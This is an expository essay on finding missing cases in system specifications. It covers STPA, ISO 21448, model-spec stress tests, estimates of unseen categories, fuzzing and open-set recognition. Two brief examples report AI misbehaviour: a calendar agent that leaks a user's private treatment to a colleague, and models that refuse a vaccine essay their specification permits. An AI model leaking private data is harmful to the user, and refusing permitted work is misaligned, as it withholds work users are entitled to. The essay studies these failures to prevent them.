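Each answer must state the context, because braking is unsafe only in some situations. The reviewer then turns each answer into a constraint, such as "the controller must not brake during a normal take-off". In step 4, the reviewer looks for ways the controller could break the constraint. It might wrongly classify the aircraft as landing because a sensor gave a false reading, because the controller misinterpreted a correct one, or because no sensor supplies the information it needs.

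That last possibility is the most useful for finding missing categories. After writing that approving a release during a freeze is unsafe, the reviewer asks in step 4 how the agent would know about the freeze. None of the five relations in the agent's glossary can record a freeze, so the reviewer has found a gap in the vocabulary.

The *Handbook* calls the four types of unsafe command "provably complete". No such proof exists for the contexts, and a reviewer who has never heard of a release freeze may enter a different context in that row. The list of commands may also be incomplete, because it comes from a diagram that somebody drew. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that an extended version found. The extended version covered more commands, including some given during development, but it was more complex and took longer.

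The evidence for STPA is encouraging but limited. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students looked for software safety requirements using STPA or one of two older methods: fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its causes, and failure mode and effects analysis, which works forwards from the ways each part can fail. STPA was the most effective of the three but also the slowest. John Thomas tested a more formal version of step 4 and reports in *Developing STPA Scenarios* (2025) that it often finds flaws nobody knew about, although its extra rules take longer to teach.

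Google has used STPA on some of its most complex systems. Each analysis took some weeks of engineers' time, and together they found hundreds of scenarios that could have led to trouble. In an earlier pilot, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a system. If Google had done the analysis at the start, it would probably have had at least four fewer major incidents, though that estimate relies on hindsight. None of these studies can measure the share of hazards that STPA misses, because nobody has a complete list to compare with.

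AI companies have been slow to adopt such methods. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the leading developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but described no systematic way of finding hazards. Mylius applied STPA to a published outline of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and found human and organisational causes of hazards as well as technical ones. Mylius suggests using STPA to check whether existing safety cases leave anything out. This was a single demonstration, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

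*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) adapts the steps to a small agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent can list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, the user books a treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent mentions the treatment to a colleague when it moves a meeting. To anticipate such problems, the designer lists everyone the agent affects, writes down what each person values, and restates each value as a loss, so that privacy, for example, becomes "private information leaks". The designer then asks which actions could cause each loss and writes requirements to prevent them.

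Doshi and colleagues translate two such requirements into rules that software outside the agent could enforce. No email may include information private to anyone other than its recipient, and every change to an event must lead to one email to each attendee. They used Alloy, a program that searches all sequences of steps up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found leaks in a model without the rules and none after the rules were added. This check gives a stronger guarantee than asking a language model to watch for leaks, but it covers only the losses on the designer's list. An agent could follow both rules and still move a high-priority meeting, another risk the researchers mention.

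### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

The car industry standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), treats missing cases as a hazard. The older ISO 26262 covers faults such as a failed component. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), ISO 21448 adds incomplete requirements and technical limitations, which can occur when nothing is broken. A "triggering condition" is a specific circumstance in which one of these problems leads to dangerous behaviour.

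The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

The main aim is to shrink area 3. When a test or an analysis reveals a hazardous scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2, and a successful fix moves it to area 1. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Moving one common scenario out of area 3 could therefore reduce the danger more than moving a hundred very rare ones.

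Engineers have to evaluate the risk from each known hazardous scenario and argue from statistical testing that the remaining risk from unknown ones is low enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating that remaining risk but does not give the number of hazardous scenarios or their likelihood. The standard also requires manufacturers to keep monitoring cars on the road, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). This is sensible because no review before release can show that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain.

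It also matters who knows about a scenario. For Uber's operators, jaywalking belonged in area 2 well before the Tempe crash, but the software's path predictor did not account for it. One low-effort review is therefore to ask the people who operate a system what they regularly encounter, then check that each component can represent it.

Language models can help search area 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes AI agents that write simulator layouts with difficulties such as clutter, narrow passages and objects that block the view. If a layout causes the navigation software to break a safety limit, the system flags it as an area 3 scenario for engineers to deal with. Each layout places objects on a grid of coordinates, so the search can find dangerous new arrangements of objects, but not kinds of events that the layout format can't represent.

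### Disagreement between models

One way to find gaps in a prose specification, which has no table to check, is to give several models the same difficult request. If they handle it differently, the specification may not settle the case.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tried this on a large scale. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the values in each pair conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising a board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will save 50%. The researchers also wrote versions in which the user clearly favours one of the values. They then collected answers from 12 models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

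For each request, a language model scored every answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly in favour). The disagreement for a request is

D = max(SD₁, SD₂)

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores for the two values. If half the models score 5 and half score 1, the standard deviation is 2. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A standard deviation can't exceed half the distance between the highest and lowest scores, so at this level at least two models must be three or more points apart. Of about 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

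Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement points to faults in a specification, using OpenAI's published one, which five of the models were supposed to follow. Three language models read the specification and decided by majority whether each answer complied. One of these judges, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five models. The judges "flagged" an answer if it broke the specification or if its compliance was unclear. Each row below covers 1,000 requests.

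| Requests | At least one of the five flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the five | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The first column of results is weak evidence, because a more varied set of answers is more likely to include a bad one. The second is better evidence, because if five models give quite different answers and none complies, there may be no answer that does. When the researchers sorted requests by level of disagreement, the share with all five answers flagged rose from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end.

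Some of these requests exposed missing cases. The specification required models to assume that users have good intentions and listed restricted content, but the list did not cover certain risky requests. Helping with these could break the safety rules, and refusing could break the rule about good intentions. In other cases the judges passed all five answers despite large differences in quality. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The specification gave no reason to prefer one kind of refusal to the other.

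The judges were not very consistent. Any two of them agreed on about 70% of answers, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues checked examples and found that most disagreements came from different readings of the specification, so disagreement can help an author find unclear passages. The disagreement also makes the percentages in the table rough. The 9.7% would have been 49.4% if a flag from any one judge had been enough.

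Agreement between models is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because models with similar training can make the same mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification says that no topic is off limits and tells models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

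A designer could use the method on a much smaller scale by giving several models the release agent's specification and a few hundred invented situations. If one situation includes a freeze and half the models approve the release anyway, the specification needs a rule about freezes. But if none of the situations includes a freeze, every model will approve and the comparison won't reveal the missing rule.

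### Review by people and by language models

Most review consists of someone reading the document. The A-7 study shows that two teams of experts can overlook 17 missing cases, but it doesn't report how many others they had already caught, so it doesn't give a detection rate. Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili tested different ways of reading requirements in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995). Reviewers who each followed a procedure for finding one particular class of fault found more faults than those with a general checklist. The checklist was no better than having no method, and meetings to combine the findings brought no net gain. This suggests giving at least one reviewer the sole job of looking for missing cases.

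Language models can read a long specification in seconds, but they may not notice what it leaves out. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with parts removed, and asked them to list what was missing. Even the strongest models had difficulty. The researchers suspected that a gap gives a model's attention mechanism nothing to attend to, so they also tried putting a placeholder wherever they had removed something. Newer models may do much better, but reviewing a real specification is harder because there is no complete original to compare it with.

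*Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) measured how often an off-the-shelf model missed known problems in engineering requirements. The model detected no unnecessary requirements in any run and consistently missed incorrect ones. Reviewers find unnecessary and missing requirements in much the same way, by comparing the document with what the system is for, so this result suggests the model may also be poor at finding omissions.

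*LLM assisted web application functional requirements generation* (2025) tested omissions more directly. Four models wrote requirements for software that manages a mess, or communal dining hall, and the researchers compared the results with a reference version. Recall is the share of the reference that a model reproduced, and precision is the share of the model's output that matched the reference. In the part describing workflows, Claude had the highest recall but low precision because it added redundant material. GPT was precise but had the lowest recall. Gemini was the most precise and left out one of the four workflows.

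When looking for missing cases, high recall is worth some wasted reading, because a person can delete a redundant item more easily than think of an absent one. Some additions may also be useful. The researchers thought so of Claude's proposal to remind the caretaker about requests that nobody had dealt with. Counting everything outside the reference as an error would be a closed-world assumption, because it treats the reference as complete.

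This was one small application, so we don't know how many missing requirements a current model would catch in an agent's specification, or how many it would invent. A designer can get a rough figure for the first by deleting some requirements from a finished specification and counting how many the model restores. The figure will probably be too high for missing categories, because somebody had already thought of every deleted requirement.

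Language models may be more useful if software gives them specific blanks to fill in. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that does this for STPA. A language model first writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure in its own words. The software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command. Five controllers with four commands each and four types of unsafe command give 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 slots. The model has to fill each slot with an unsafe command or a reason why none applies, so it can't accidentally skip a combination. However, the software creates slots only for commands in the control structure, so any command the model left out there gets none.

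Tetteh and colleagues tested the tool by having it analyse its own design, then checking the result for 29 safety principles. Of these, 21 concerned the content of an analysis and eight the machinery around it, such as keeping a log. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, working together, recovered 18 of the 21 and all eight. A weaker pair recovered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight, so the choice of model clearly matters. But the scoring only searched the text for set patterns of words, and the test instructions already contained the principles, so the results are little evidence of whether the tool would find an unfamiliar gap. The researchers also warn that such tools can cite safety standards that don't exist, so an engineer still has to check what they add.

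### Fallback clauses

A designer who can't complete a list can end it with "other". This covers every unforeseen case, and it is good practice for most lists in an agent specification. But it also turns off the completeness check. In Rust, an underscore at the end of a list of cases stands for everything else, so the compiler reports no missing cases. If a programmer later adds the status "frozen", code with an underscore still compiles, and it treats a frozen release like every other unlisted case. The same would have happened with the A-7's fourth steering phase if the outdated tables had ended with "otherwise".

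Other tables in the A-7 document did have such a fallback, but it was implicit. They listed the events that switch the software from one mode to another, and any unlisted event left the mode unchanged. Heitmeyer and colleagues could check these tables for overlaps, and reported 57, but they couldn't check for missing cases, because an event that the writers had forgotten looked the same as one they wanted the software to ignore. Planning languages have the same problem with effects that an action's description leaves out.

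A specification can also include a fallback that doesn't help, like the label "other" in the Tempe crash. Google describes a similar failure from 2021. One of its tools automatically reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. The tool received incorrect data about a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene if it was wrong. But it never notified anyone, so the reduction took effect and caused a significant outage.

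The delay was meant for unforeseen errors. It worked as designed but failed to protect against them because no person or program had the job of responding during those weeks. The *STPA Handbook* warns of a related problem: a controller that receives no feedback may assume a default value and carry on.

In the calendar agent example, the user handles the fallback. Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool label its data, including whether it contains personal information (yes, no or unsure). If the label is "unsure", the system asks the user before the data goes anywhere. They point out that people who see too many such requests stop reading them. If the same kind of case keeps reaching the fallback, it needs its own category.

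A reviewer can check each fallback in a specification with four questions:

- What does the system do when a case reaches the fallback, and is that safe in the worst case the reviewer can think of?
- Does every later component have its own response to "other", or does one of them treat it as an ordinary value?
- Who finds out, and is there still time to act?
- Does anyone go through the recorded cases and add new categories?

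Even a good fallback helps only if the system sends new cases to it. A compiler can guarantee this because every value in a program belongs to a declared type, but a classifier may label a tractor a cat even when "none of these" is an option.

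## Estimating what testing has not shown

A reviewer who finds ten missing cases doesn't know whether two or two hundred more remain. A log of test runs or real requests can help narrow the estimate. If many kinds of case occur only once in a long log, there are probably others that haven't occurred yet.

According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher, invented a way to estimate the missing mass. This is the probability that the next case belongs to a category not yet seen.

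### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose the team behind the release agent goes through 5,000 past requests and labels each with the reason that settled it, such as a failed test or a missing approval. Fifteen of the reasons occur exactly once. If n is the number of trials and f₁ is the number of categories that occur once, then

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n = 15 / 5,000 = 0.3%

Of the next 100,000 requests, about 300 should therefore turn on a reason that is absent from the log. The formula follows from a short argument:

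1. Imagine one more request, which makes 5,001. Its reason is new exactly when that reason occurs only once among all 5,001.
2. If the requests come in random order, the extra one is as likely as any other to have a reason that occurs only once.
3. Its chance of having one is therefore the expected number of such reasons among the 5,001 requests, divided by 5,001.
4. A single request hardly changes that number, so the 15 from the log can stand in for it.

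The argument doesn't depend on how many reasons exist or how common each one is. The result is rough, since 20 reasons seen only once, instead of 15, would have given 0.4%. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes alternatives with less bias, but the simple version is good enough to distinguish a missing mass near 0.3% from one near 3%.

The log also helps a team decide whether to keep testing. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), which applies these ideas to generative models, uses the number of categories that occur exactly twice, f₂, to estimate how fast the missing mass falls. Each further trial lowers it by about 2f₂/n². If five reasons appear exactly twice in the log, another 1,000 requests would lower the missing mass only from 0.3% to about 0.26%.

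### How many categories are missing

A missing mass of 0.3% could come from one unseen reason or from hundreds of very rare ones. The ecologists' estimator Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower bound on their number, f₀:

f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2f₂) = 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5

To see where this comes from, let λ be the expected number of times a rare category occurs in a log of this length. The category occurs zero times, once and twice with probabilities of about e^(-λ), λe^(-λ) and λ²e^(-λ)/2. Summing these over all categories gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂, which satisfy f₁² ≤ 2f₀f₂ by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

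The two sides are equal only if all the categories are equally common. If some are much rarer than others, the true number may be far above 22.5. The bound holds for expected values, so the figure from a single log can be too high by chance.

If about 22 unseen reasons share a probability of 0.3%, each settles one request in 7,500 on average. Neither estimate measures harm. The 300 unfamiliar requests might all be harmless, or one of them might be a release during a security freeze.

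### Events that have never happened

A team may worry about one particular event, such as the agent approving a release that exposes customers' passwords. If the event has probability p in each trial, the probability that it never occurs in n independent trials is (1 - p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n (the rule of three), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is -2.996. After 5,000 trials without the event, the team can be 95% confident that its probability is below 0.06%.

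Showing that an event happens less than once in a million trials would therefore take three million trials without it. The rule also applies only to an event named in advance, whereas the Good-Turing estimate covers all the unnamed events together.

### Species estimates in software testing

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on millions of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats this like an ecological survey, in which each input is an animal and the path it takes through the program is its species. In one example, the fuzzer AFL spent a week testing libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files.

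| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths taken twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

After a day of testing with AFL, a tester could expect to wait about 15 minutes for the next new path. Because AFL had found no crashes and Böhme counted a crash as a separate species, the chance that the next input would reveal a new species was also an upper limit on the chance that it would crash the program. The alternative measure of progress, the time since the last new path, could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

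We can check the Chao estimates against the rest of the week. The 12-hour figures imply about 1,430 undiscovered paths, but AFL found only about 450 more by the end of the week. The 24-hour figures imply about 107, and AFL found roughly 300 more. The estimates were useful for deciding whether to continue, but they were poor counts of the remaining paths.

A likely reason is that AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new paths instead of sampling at random, so the chance of reaching a given path changes as the test goes on. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and point out that the chance of finding a specific error rises over time. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), they showed that existing methods significantly underestimated the remaining risk. The same problem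 can affect tests of an AI agent if the testers use early failures to choose what to try next.

Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, report that such estimators also tend to underestimate how much code is reachable. They plan to test the suggested remedy of waiting to trust the estimate until the number of program parts reached exactly once equals the number reached exactly twice.

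The Good-Turing estimate can also be far too high when one run reveals many new things at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe a program with a long, rarely used branch. The 100th run enters this branch for the first time, and the number of code elements that have occurred exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing that number by the 100 runs gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such element. There are three, so their estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of Good-Turing's.

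This correction matters for agents because a single failed run can fill a log with unfamiliar messages that all have the same cause, and a team should count that run only once.

Nobody knows the true number of reachable elements in a large program, so the accuracy of these methods is hard to judge. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing 12 estimators on artificial programs for which the answer is known. For real programs, it proposes grouping the same data into blocks of different lengths, such as 15 and 60 minutes, and checking that the estimated total stays about the same. A team can do this with its own log with almost no extra work, by counting per session and then per day. A wide difference between the two results is a reason to distrust the estimate.

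### Prediction sets with a place for new labels

A classifier can use these estimates to decide when to allow for a new label. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of possible labels, with a guarantee that the set contains the right one in, say, 90% of cases. It compares each new input with labelled examples and keeps every label that fits about as well as the true labels fitted those examples.

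Standard conformal prediction sets can include only labels that occur in the data. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, prove that the coverage guarantee fails if the missing mass, the probability that a new input has an unseen label, is larger than the permitted error rate. For example, if half of all new inputs have unseen labels, a set of known labels can contain the correct one at most half the time, whatever error rate the designer chose.

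Their method can add a "joker" to the set, which stands for every unseen label. To decide whether to add it, the method gives each input a score for how much it resembles the common categories, and calculates

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

Here k is the number of one-off examples that score at least as high as the new input. If the input looks less familiar than all of them, k equals f₁ and p is almost exactly the Good-Turing estimate. If it looks more familiar than all of them, p falls to 1/(n + 1). The method leaves out the joker when p is no larger than the allowance the designer has set aside for missing new labels.

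Xie and colleagues tested this on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, with a target of 80%. When the sample of labelled photographs was small, many test photographs showed people who were not in the sample, and the standard method missed the target. The new method met the target at every sample size from 2,000 to 6,000, though it sometimes included the joker for people who were in the sample. The version that performed best has a guarantee only for very large samples, and the proofs do not cover the procedure it uses to choose its allowances.

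The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hold while the method misses every new one. In the release log, p can never exceed 16/5,001, or 0.32%, so with an allowance of 1% the joker would never appear. Every request with a new reason would get a wrong set of labels, but these requests are so rare that the system could still be right 90% of the time. Xie and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations where new labels were rare. A designer who cares about rare cases has to set the allowance well below the missing mass and accept more false alarms.

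### A model that passed its tests and lost

All these estimates describe cases like those in the log, but an agent's own choices can lead it to quite different ones. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured how much harm this can do. In the experiments, a language model reads the rules of a game and some sample games, then writes a program that predicts the result of each move. A planner chooses its moves by simulating games with this program. The usual check is whether the program predicts every move correctly in random games, but the *Algebraic World Model* experiments showed that a model can match every recorded move and still be wrong.

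In the main game, each player tries to capture the other's general on a 5 × 5 board. Aguilar Martín added a rule that the player with more pieces wins if both generals survive for 100 moves, but left it out of the text given to the language model. The rule decided only 2.5% of random games, because random players usually blunder long before the limit. Competent players reached the limit in 28% to 43% of games, depending on the experiment.

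To isolate the effect of the missing rule, Aguilar Martín used a hand-written program that lacked only this rule. The program was right about more than 98% of the positions that its planner visited. Against a planner with the full rules, that planner had a win rate of 0.404, counting draws as half a win. When both planners had the full rules, the rate was 0.495. Each figure comes from 2,400 games, and the 95% range for the difference of 0.091 is 0.065 to 0.117, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

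Programs written by a language model did worse. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 from the incomplete rules, and nine passed the check. Those nine had a win rate of 0.345, compared with 0.499 for a planner with the full rules in the same conditions. In all nine cases, the missing rule had never come up in the sample games. With the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and their win rate was 0.471.

Aguilar Martín summarises the risk in a formula:

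expected harm = c × (1 - r)ᴺ

Here c is the drop in win rate when the rule is missing, r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of random games in the check. The second factor is the chance that all N games miss the rule. For a rule that comes up in 2.5% of random games:

| Random games in the check | Chance that all miss the rule | Expected drop in win rate |
|---|---|---|
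| 40 | 0.975⁴⁰ = 36% | 0.091 × 0.36 = 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.975¹⁰⁰ = 8% | 0.091 × 0.08 = 0.007 |

If a rule comes up in 2.5% of random games, a tester needs about 120 games to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. This is the rule of three solved for the number of games (3/0.025 = 120). For a rule that comes up in one random game in a thousand, the tester would need about 3,000.

Aguilar Martín proves that the rule of three applies to a program that was finished before anyone drew the test games. If the program passes all N games, then with 95% confidence at most about 3/N of such games would expose an error. A perfect score is much weaker evidence if a language model corrected the program until it fit those same games.

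The danger is greatest for rules that are rare in tests and common in use, but many games have no such rules. In Connect Four, every rule that made a large difference to competent players also came up in at least 12% of random games, so 40 random games would almost certainly reveal any given one. Small games with complete rules also showed no problem. In noughts and crosses, a program that passed the random check predicted every legal move correctly in all 5,478 reachable positions.

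### Why more examples did not repair the model

The obvious repair is to show the language model some games in which the missing rule matters. Aguilar Martín tried this in several ways with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini:

- With 54 real examples of the rule and up to 12 rounds of correction, both models still failed about 4% of the checks and neither wrote the rule.
- With 120 examples from artificial positions, the larger model's accuracy collapsed to 0.4%, because it damaged parts of the program that had been correct.
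- With the rule added to the text, the model got it right on the first attempt, and the planner's win rate rose to 0.53.

Aguilar Martín then found that the error messages sent to the models had been cut off before they showed the correct results, so the models had rarely received the evidence in a readable form. After Aguilar Martín fixed this, all 12 new programs still lacked the rule, although the models had corrected almost everything else in nine of them.

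One explanation is that the models treated the written rules as complete. In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet considered the positions its program got wrong, then concluded that the program "already matched the specification". If so, the models made a closed-world assumption about the instructions, strong enough to outweigh contrary evidence. But these models are no longer the strongest available, and the tests outside the GPT-5 family covered only a few programs, so newer models may well do better.

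### Checking where competent play goes

The missing rule mattered mainly in competent play, so Aguilar Martín also added competent play to the check. This experiment used an artificial game called Beacon, in which each player has a hidden type. Each player must first make eight safe moves, and the other player can work out their type by watching these moves. In the final round, each player guesses the other's type. Competent players always reach this round, but two random players both reach it in only one in 65,536 games.

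Aguilar Martín broke one part of a correct program so that it inferred the wrong type only in the final round. The check compared 8,156 inferences across 2,000 random games and found no errors, but the program lost all 1,200 games it played against a correct one. When one of the random games was replaced with a game played by a competent planner, the check found four errors and rejected the program.

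One game was enough because competent play in Beacon always reaches the faulty part. If competent play reached it in only 28% of games, it would take ten games to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. The check also requires a correct version of the game for comparison, which a team testing a household robot or a release agent doesn't have. The closest substitute is to let the agent work under supervision on realistic tasks and have people check the outcomes, especially in situations that the agent seeks out but random tests rarely reach.

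This kind of check shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't supply the missing rule. In the board game, the reliable fix was for a person to write the rule down.

### Testing the assumptions

The estimates are less reliable the more the trials differ from deployment. If the release log covers three quiet months and the security team freezes releases every December, the estimate of 0.3% applies only to quiet months. Near-copies among the trials also make the estimates less reliable. For example, 5,000 test requests generated from 50 templates contain much less information than 5,000 independent ones, and the templates may make every category look common.

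A team can test part of this by splitting its log in two by date, though the test can't detect a change that hasn't happened yet. Suppose ten reasons occur exactly once in the first 2,500 requests. The Good-Turing estimate is then 10/2,500, or 0.4%, so about ten of the next 2,500 requests should have reasons absent from the first half. If the actual number is 60, conditions have changed, and the estimate for future requests is probably too low as well.

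The estimates also assume that someone recognises a new category and records it as new. If the release team had labelled each request using only the five relations in the agent's glossary, every label might occur hundreds of times. The Good-Turing estimate would then be zero, because no category occurred only once, even if those labels hid several requests made during a freeze.

The opposite mistake is to describe every request in such detail that no two are alike. Every category then occurs once, and the estimated missing mass is 100%. A sensible compromise is to put two cases in the same category if the agent should handle them the same way.

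Automatic checks can miss a category for the same reason, because they compare only what somebody has specified. In another of Aguilar Martín's experiments, a language model wrote a program for a version of noughts and crosses in which neither player can see the centre square. Without the rule about the hidden square, the program still predicted 100% of the moves correctly, so it passed. But only 2% of its predictions about what a player could see were correct, and the check on moves did not cover those predictions.

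For these reasons, people need to read some of the raw cases and describe them in their own words before sorting them into categories. They should choose the cases at random and include ones the system handled with high confidence, since a classifier can label a tractor a cat with high confidence. If they read 500 cases and find none in the wrong category, the rule of three puts the share of misfiled cases below 0.6%. That limit is twice the 0.3% missing mass in the release example, so a team relying on the 0.3% figure would have to read several thousand cases. Software can reduce the reading by picking out unusual cases, but the team then also has to estimate how often the software misses a new category, which it can do with benchmarks that withhold some classes from training.

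## Testing with categories withheld from training

A team can measure how often a system misses new categories by removing a few known categories from the training data, training the system on the rest, and then testing it on the removed ones. The system's task, called open-set recognition, is to classify inputs from the categories it was trained on and reject inputs from any others.

### The procedure

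Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), in *Open Horizons*, give a simple example. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The test has five steps:

1. Choose classes to withhold. Bhatti and colleagues kept aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer and dogs, and withheld frogs, horses, ships and trucks.
2. Train the classifier on the rest, so that it has six outputs and no label for a frog.
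3. Mix both groups at test time, using photographs that the classifier has not seen before.
4. Set a threshold. The classifier gives each photograph a score, such as its highest softmax probability, and the system answers "unknown" if the score is below the threshold.
5. Measure how accurately the system labels the known classes and how often it rejects the withheld ones.

Both measurements are necessary because a system can reject every frog by always answering "unknown", or keep its full accuracy on cats by never giving that answer.

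Researchers often compare methods across all possible thresholds, but a deployed system needs a single threshold. The tester should choose it without looking at the withheld classes, because nobody will have examples of the real unknowns in advance. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can spot unfamiliar types of epileptic seizure in recordings of brain activity. They set the threshold so that the software accepted 95% of recordings of known seizure types from one group of patients, then measured the results on other patients.

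Step 2 is harder than it looks because most classifiers now build on a network someone else has trained. Bhatti and colleagues trained only the last layer on the six known classes. One of the pretrained networks they used, CLIP, had been trained on a huge collection of captioned images that almost certainly included frogs and trucks. A network may therefore have been trained on images of a withheld class even though that class is missing from the labels.

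### AUROC and precision at 95% recall

Suppose the classifier for cats, dogs and horses gets 20 photographs of these animals, all of which it labels correctly, and 20 photographs of tractors and other things it has no label for. Its highest probability for each photograph falls into one of four bands:

| Highest probability | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 100% | 12 | 2 |
| 70% to 90% | 5 | 4 |
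| 50% to 70% | 2 | 6 |
| Below 50% | 1 | 8 |

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Here there are 20 × 20 = 400 pairs. The known image is in a higher band in 302 of them, and both are in the same band in 64, which count as half:

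AUROC = (302 + 64/2) / 400 = 83.5%

Precision at 95% recall is closer to what a user would notice. Recall is the share of correctly labelled known images that the system accepts, and precision is the share of accepted images that it labels correctly. To accept 19 of the 20 known images, the threshold has to be 50%, which also lets in 12 unknown ones:

precision at 95% recall = 19 / (19 + 12) = 61%

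An AUROC of 83.5% sounds respectable, but at this threshold almost four in ten accepted answers are wrong.

Precision also depends on the mix of known and unknown images. With 2,000 known images in the same proportions and the same 20 unknown ones, the system would accept 1,900 known images and 12 unknown ones. Its precision would be 99.4%, but its AUROC would still be 83.5%. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how many of the test images were unknown.

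### Open space risk

Walter Scheirer and colleagues gave the problem its standard formulation in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They defined open space as the part of the input space that is far from any training example. A classifier takes an open space risk whenever it assigns a known label there:

R(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 if the classifier recognises x as a known class and 0 otherwise. O is the open space, and S is a large region that contains both O and the training examples. The risk is the share of the region the classifier accepts that lies in open space.

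For example, suppose a classifier recognises horses by weight alone. The horses in its training data weighed 400 to 600 kg, and it learned the rule "over 300 kg". On a scale that runs to 10,000 kg, this rule accepts a range of 9,700 kg, of which 9,500 kg is outside the training range. The open space risk is 9,500/9,700, or 98%, and a tractor weighing 4,000 kg counts as a horse. Adding an upper limit of 700 kg cuts the risk to 200/400, or 50%, and excludes the tractor. Scheirer and colleagues similarly took a classifier that normally has a single boundary and added a second one on the far side of the known examples.

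A cow weighing 500 kg would still pass, because that weight is within the range of the training horses. Reducing open space risk helps with things that look unlike anything in the training data, but not with a new category whose measurements match a known one. The formula also weights every part of open space equally, although some kinds of unknown are much more likely to appear than others. Testing with withheld classes avoids this second problem by using real objects.

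### Ordinary accuracy and open-set performance

Many papers after 2013 proposed methods for open-set recognition and reported that they clearly beat the simplest one, which rejects an image if its highest softmax probability is low. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that most of this advantage disappeared when they trained the simple method's classifier better. They trained it for longer, used more varied versions of the training images and applied a few other standard techniques. They also scored images by the highest logit instead of the highest probability. With these changes, the simple method achieved the best results on four of six benchmarks.

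The reason seems to be that open-set performance rises with accuracy on known classes. Across the standard benchmarks, the correlation between this accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, it was 0.88 when the withheld classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not. Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate classifiers also have better-calibrated probabilities, so a low probability is a more reliable sign that the prediction is wrong.

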